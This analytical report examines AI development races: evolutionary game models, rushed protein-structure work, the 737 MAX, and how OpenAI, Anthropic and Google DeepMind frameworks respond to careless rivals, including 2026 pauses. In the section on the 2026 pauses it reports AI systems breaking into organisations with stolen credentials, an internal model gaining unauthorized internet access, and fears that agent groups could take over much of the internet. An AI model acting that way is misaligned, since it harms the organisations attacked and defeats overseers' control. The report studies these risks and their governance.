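The theory in the table comes from a line of work that began with *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The Anh Han is also an author of the human experiment and the language-model study, so the three are not independent of each other.

Han and colleagues model many teams that race in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe teams work s times as fast but have a probability p of losing everything. Teams tend to imitate others that earn more, so a profitable strategy spreads even if nobody works out why.

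In a short race, the final prize is worth much more than anything a team earns along the way. Suppose a team meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much, and it arrives s times as fast. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if an unsafe team's chance of keeping its winnings is below 1/(3s), which means

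p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If every team is unsafe, they share the same prize as safe teams would, but s times as fast. The teams as a group are therefore better off being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

With s at 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 78 and 33 percent. Between the two thresholds, every team would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe conduct takes over anyway. With five teams in each race, the first threshold rises to 94 percent, because a careful team is more likely to have at least one careless rival, which then wins.

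In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize. A team that copies its rival does well there because it loses out to an unsafe team only in the first round. With the experiment's payoffs and no outside monitoring, copying beats constant unsafe work when the risk p is above 25 percent. So at a risk of 60 percent, careless teams take over in a short race but die out in a long one. The careful developer is in a short race because its rival's deployment is only six months away.

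The long race also has a range of risks, from 25 to 50 percent, in which careful conduct spreads even though the teams would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in this range. Their advice depends on counting only the teams' own earnings as welfare. By the same measure, if skipping half the safety work doubles a team's speed in a short race, haste is best for everyone as long as the risk is below 50 percent. The careful developer's rushed system, with its 20 percent risk of catastrophe, is well below that threshold. The result may be reasonable for a product that could bankrupt its maker, but it can't be applied to a disaster that would kill other people.

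Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster ruins both the careless team and its rival. The result of the short race doesn't change, because a careful team that has missed the prize has little left to lose. In the long race, the threshold for the copying strategy rises from 25 to 50 percent. Careful teams do worse than before because caution no longer protects them from the disaster, much as a shared disaster cancelled out of the comparison in Tan's model.

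*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) also reports simulations in which unsafe conduct spread much less when a few teams had many connections and most had few than when all teams interacted equally often. Real industries look more like the first case, which gives some support to the hope that a prominent careful company will influence others.

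But all of this takes time, because teams in these models adjust by watching many races and seeing who did well. Developers of very dangerous systems may not get another chance after even one disaster.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Scientists have raced one another for much longer than AI companies have, and structural biology keeps unusually good records of the results. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses 20,434 newly solved structures to test whether competition makes the work worse.

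They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be involved in a late race between two teams. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a typical structure from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom quarter.

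Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference. Comparing structures from the same lead scientist reduced the quality gap to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed was no longer clear. So some of the quality gap comes from which scientists choose promising proteins, but much of it remains.

The best comparison is with government-funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of protein structures. These groups published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with over 80 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear that someone would publish first. Their quality fell less as proteins became more promising, and on the most promising proteins they did better work than the scientists who were racing. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how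 much competition scientists believed they faced. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

This is stronger evidence than the race game, because the scientists were doing their real jobs and their careers depended on the results. The government groups also received far less of the credit that comes with publication, which shows that careful workers can produce better results without being better rewarded.

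Scientists gained less from coming first than their rush might suggest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), their papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. Second place therefore gets about 44 percent of the two teams' combined citations. In Tan's numerical example, a share of 40 percent was enough to stop competitors from deploying at a loss. Scientists hurried anyway, perhaps because they overestimate what they would lose by coming second, or because a top journal matters more to a career than citations do. Sharing the profits from AI might therefore slow companies down less than Tan's model predicts.

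Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeated experiments, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under other assumptions about cost. Slowing down would have been cheaper for the first teams. An AI developer can also repair many faults after release, but a repair can't undo a catastrophe that a fault has already caused.

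### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a better-known case of a company hurrying to catch up. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken longer. In the summer of 2011, with American Airlines about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

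The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Congressional investigators listed the pressure to compete with the A320neo among the causes.

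The competitive pressure on Boeing was real, but it can't fully explain the 737 MAX crashes. Airbus also put new engines on an older design and delivered its plane more than a year before Boeing, without a comparable disaster. Boeing's mistakes, such as relying on one sensor, would have been easy to avoid. The case also can't show how often haste ends badly, because people remember the 737 MAX for its crashes and don't write reports about hurried aircraft that turned out to be safe.

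Boeing had strong commercial reasons to be careful, since a crash was certain to damage the company and kill its customers' passengers, but those reasons did not make it careful enough. An AI developer that dismisses the risks would see even less reason for care.

### Whether it is rational to do what others do

In the race game, people were unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent, although two players who stay safe earn 59 points each. This doesn't show that they were foolish, because a player can't choose what the other one does. In a nine-round race against someone who is unsafe in a random 56 percent of rounds, a player who is always safe earns about 7 points on average, one who is always unsafe earns about 12, and one who is unsafe in six rounds earns about 37. When most people behave this way, a selfish player does well to behave in much the same way, even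 though both players would be better off if neither did.

Real opponents partly copy the other player, so safe play would earn more against them than against this random one. How much more is uncertain, because the experiment doesn't establish how strongly they copy. A careful developer faces the same uncertainty, since cutting safety time is a mistake if the rival is likely to respond by moving its own date forward. The experiment makes such a reaction more plausible, but its probability can't be estimated from average players in an online panel, because a company that has dismissed the danger for years may not react like them.

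The best choice also changes once a player cares about anyone else. In the example above, being unsafe in six rounds raises the chance that at least one player suffers a setback from about 50 percent to 67 percent. Suppose every race with a setback also harmed people outside the game, and a player counted their losses equally with its own. That player would prefer being safe in every round to being unsafe in six if the harm exceeded about 175 points, which is less than twice the prize. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, the harm to outsiders would be many thousands of times larger than anything the developer could win.

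## What AI developers have promised and done when rivals press ahead

Several AI companies have described in writing part of how they will respond to a careless competitor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which describe how each company will manage catastrophic risks. New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so a clause about competitors can have legal as well as commercial consequences.

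### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI announced a clause of this kind in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new ones, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

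Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area if another company develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm what the other company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

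OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shortened this to "may adjust our requirements", then gave the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

This clause would give the careful developer in the running example little help before month six. The rival has not deployed yet, and it would be hard to confirm that a system still in development will lack safeguards at release, so knowing the planned date is not enough to invoke the clause.

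After month six, the answer depends on how far the two systems' risks overlap. Suppose the developer still plans to deploy at month twelve and considers dropping safeguards, which would raise its system's risk of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent, still below the rival's 30 percent. If the risks are independent and deploying second does not reduce the rival's risk, the total risk rises from 37 to 44 percent, and the clause forbids the change. If the developer's system could cause a catastrophe only where the rival's would have caused one anyway, the total risk stays at 30 percent, and the clause allows it. A company that wants to relax its rules therefore has an incentive to conclude that its risks overlap with its rivals'.

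Rivals affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, because its safety advisers consider the existing risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described stricter monitoring and alignment requirements during training but did not mention the competitor clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September the company used the existing framework to classify a new model, Astra, as its first with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

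Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures, ideally in a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, used in aviation and nuclear power. By November OpenAI required a safety review before its staff could use a model outside research, and another before release to customers. Its practice therefore became stricter in 2026, even though its own written policy allowed it to loosen its requirements.

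In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

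The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay for the sake of the stricter, industry-wide standard in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

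- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

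A rival that dismisses safety and is six months from deployment would probably cancel both promises, because six months is "soon" on any ordinary reading and one careless competitor breaks the condition that all of them are careful. The policy therefore contains no promise to delay in the case this report is about. A third commitment, to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, would still apply, but it doesn't require a delay.

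Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, though it still may. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* slightly overstated this change by reporting that Anthropic would not stop. Since April, the policy has also explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances. Readers can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic would use these freedoms.

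In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. The framework gave no test for deciding when others had fallen short. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

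| Developer | Effect of a careless rival | What the developer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's | That the rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Its promises to delay lapse, but its basic safeguards remain | Nothing, because the promises apply only when it has strong evidence that rivals are absent or careful |
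| Google DeepMind (2025) | It may not adopt all of its planned measures | No stated test |

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic matters most when nobody knows what a rival is doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's normal rules apply unless it can show that the rival is careless, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or careful. Karnofsky has admitted that Anthropic finds both very hard to know.

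### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different promise in its Charter of April 2018. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

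This promise is sensible for the case it covers. Suppose the rival due to deploy in six months were also careful, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.90 if the developer withdrew and 0.81 if it deployed its own 10 percent system too. Withdrawing would also remove the rival's reason to hurry.

But in the Charter, OpenAI promised to help only a project that shares its concern for safety, so the promise does not cover a rival that dismisses safety. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor is value-aligned, and few companies would want to say that about the competitor most likely to beat them.

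It is unclear whether OpenAI would honour the promise today. Its August 2026 explanation of why it had slowed down doesn't mention the promise. Someone who trusts Anthropic's intentions and expects very powerful AI within two years could argue that the promise's condition is nearly met, but OpenAI and Anthropic still compete for the same customers. Assisting a direct competitor might also raise competition-law problems. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

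### What different promises reward

If several companies have a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. Suppose four companies each deploy a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a fifth deploys one with a 30 percent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is about 0.46. Each of the four may compare itself with the careless company rather than the other three, so all four could let their risk rise to just under 30 percent and still be "more protective". The chance of no catastrophe would then fall to about 0.17. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

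With k at 0.7, a fixed promise not to deploy early leaves the developer 2.8 percentage points worse off if the rival's date can't change. But if the rival would have responded to the developer's preparations by moving to month four, the promise leaves the developer about four points better off.

A promise has that effect only if the rival believes it. Anthropic's original policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, even though the policy looked fixed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quotes an earlier warning that responsible companies might keep such promises "while irresponsible actors rush forward with dangerous AI". Anthropic's critics therefore can't fairly claim that nobody foresaw the problem.

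Critics of companies that drop their safety promises have a good argument about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing openly that it would not keep its earlier promises. But he thinks that people had relied on them, and that breaking them made later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. Two companies that would rather not race can stop only if each believes the other will. A company that changes a prominent promise under competitive pressure gives the other a reason to doubt it, even if it had good reasons for the change.

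Outside verification can make a conditional promise more credible. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

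Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In October it gave such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, each with a defined task.

Access to the training process matters because hidden progress makes agreements fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. If a company allowed it, an evaluator who knows about its unreleased models could also tell others whether its six-month deployment date is real.

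METR's earlier review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is an example of what outsiders can find. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used scores from unreleased models to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. No one could have measured this acceleration from public releases alone. METR attributed most of it to AI.

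Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what causes the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second would appeal to anyone who fears a race, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's summary.

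Verification can show reluctant companies that others are reluctant too. It has no effect on a company that refuses to admit evaluators, as a dismissive rival probably would. Only a government could require such companies to admit them.

### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026, before any of the pauses, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented OpenAI's position as a different approach. The two are compatible, but OpenAI's gives a company less reason to slow down before a government acts.

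Then the companies' own models caused a series of incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the startup Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August, and Google did in September.

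On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many projects involving Astra had to wait until they met new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed until they met the requirements, however long that took.

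Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents and had also stopped some cybersecurity tests. Axios reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal a pause, so the companies had not publicly coordinated their pauses.

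Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and the resignation set off much of the debate, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Amodei's own reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

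He proposed embedded evaluators, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Only the first could begin with one company. The heads of several rival companies backed the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

The president's refusal was partial. By Amodei's account, a White House accord on superintelligence later recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators. The administration also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits how fast anyone may build, but each could help a developer learn what its rivals are doing.

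OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model gained unauthorized internet access. On 28 September it halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The halted release is closer to the six-month case than the training pauses are, since the model was ready to deploy and competitors were selling theirs.

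In November Anthropic crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the organisation's report that AI progress at Anthropic already met the policy's description of "dramatic acceleration" (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company's filing for its share listing had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met", and that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

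The promises about competitors therefore became relevant to a real model for the first time. Whether they require a delay depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and under the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether that is "soon".

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. According to Lotz, he stressed that no security incident had prompted it. He presented the delay as a voluntary first step towards the kind of law he wants, not as a requirement of company policy. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become.

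### What competitors did meanwhile, and what it cost

Anthropic and other companies kept building. METR found that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, around the time of Amodei's call for pacing. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after halting its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro earlier that month. In August, the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up.

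The pauses didn't stop the race, but these events don't show that anyone sped up because a competitor had paused, which is the reaction that would most worry a careful developer. Kimi would probably have come out in November anyway, since companies plan major releases far in advance and the pause elsewhere lasted only two weeks. We also can't tell from these events what a longer pause would have done.

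OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. The lost time is easier to estimate than the lost money. If Anthropic's six weeks delayed its next model by just as long and Moonshot AI kept its pace, a 93-day lead would shrink to 51 days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic is using some of the time to improve its training data, which may speed up later work.

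The careful developer in the running example is asked to let its rival deploy six months earlier. No company did anything like that in 2026. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and remain a leading company, but poor evidence of what happens to one that lets a competitor deploy half a year ahead of it.

Anthropic had also just become much better able to afford a delay. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and according to KTVU the listing raised a record $81 billion. A smaller company that depended on its next release to pay for computing power might not survive a similar pause.

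### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy of setting an example a "race to the top". He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

By that definition, the strategy gives a developer no reason to deploy just before month six. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, as a company following this strategy sometimes should.

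The strategy can still add to the pressure on others. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because the "top" Anthropic is aiming for is far from safe enough. Amodei concedes that the strategy also works from second place, though less well, so Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to be ahead.

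He is also slightly suspicious of Amodei's evidence from recruitment. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its responsible practices, so competitors may get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to candidates. That would still push competitors toward responsible practices, but the effect might not last once they noticed the exaggeration.

Other critics blame Anthropic more directly. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement by prominent people condemning the company for pursuing AI that can build itself. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Anthropic was the company most to blame for taking this risk. According to Techkoll, he claimed that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage.

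Tegmark's claim about investors is his own account, but METR's findings support the broader complaint. Anthropic did develop faster in the year its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If leading companies create most of the pressure they describe as outside their control, they can't use it as an excuse without explaining why they kept creating it. Anthropic's best answer is that others would have built similar systems anyway, with less care. That is plausible for 2026, when several companies are closely matched, but harder to assess for the years when Anthropic helped create that situation.

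The critics have good reason to call the delays small. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks every year and otherwise continued at 1.9 times its speed before October 2025, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as it did before then. The actual delay affects only the initial training of one model, so it slows the company less than a full six-week stop would.

The new 14-day wait before using a frontier model for research on its successors is also short, but it could matter if new models arrive often. Three training runs in about three months suggest a new model roughly every six weeks. If each one advanced the frontier, the wait would take up about a third of the time until the next. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the new model's improvement over it.

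A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would preserve commercial advantage, which a newcomer might read as a promise that the leaders will stay in front. He acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. Audits and evaluators also cost large companies a smaller share of their income than they cost small ones.

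How much a rule favors the leading developers depends on its design. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve applies to the leaders and lets others catch up, so it should weaken the leaders' position. A licence that every developer needs before training could strengthen it. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A self-interested company can support a good rule, so observers should judge each proposal by which developers it slows.

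### Other ways to respond to a careless rival

A developer that learns its rival's deployment date could warn a government instead of hurrying. If k is 0.7, the developer does as well by keeping its own schedule as by cutting safety time when the warning has only about a 24 percent chance of delaying the rival by more than six months.

Officials have reason to be sceptical of a company that asks them to delay its competitor. The company's warning about its competitor would be more credible if it had outside evaluators of its own and accepted the same tests it wanted for the competitor. Amodei's proposals for American law would subject all frontier developers to compulsory risk assessments, testing by agencies or licensed organisations, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He also wants states to remain free to go further than any federal law.

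In late 2026, a warning to state governments might have more effect than one to the White House. Lotz reports that states have led AI regulation so far and that pressure in Washington for new restrictions is growing. No American authority can order a foreign company to delay, but the United States can restrict its access to chips. Amodei argues that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

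Sharing safety methods is quicker because it needs nobody's permission. OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases while it was still working on the full framework. Anthropic's policy commits it to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it sees strong evidence that the safeguard is better, so a published method can have some effect even without a law. A dismissive rival has made no such commitment and would probably adopt only methods that require few resources. The developer also has to separate safety methods from knowledge that makes models more capable, a problem McCandlish gave as a reason for redacting METR's report.

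The developer can also prepare defences against a system it can't stop. Pachocki described an urgent need to get ready for developments like OpenAI's "happening outside of OpenAI and in the broader world". Defence can include repairing important software and preparing for biological attacks. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share with policymakers ways of detecting them early. The six months' warning is useful because someone has to act on that advice before the rival deploys.

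These measures can add up even if each achieves little. Suppose a warning to regulators, shared safety methods and better defences each removed a tenth of the rival's remaining risk. The risk would fall from 30 to about 22 percent, and the chance of no catastrophe if the developer stayed out would be 0.78. Cutting safety time achieves that only if k is above about 0.92, assuming a developer busy with an early release does none of this work. It could do some, but its best security researchers can't spend the same months both preparing a launch and repairing other people's networks.
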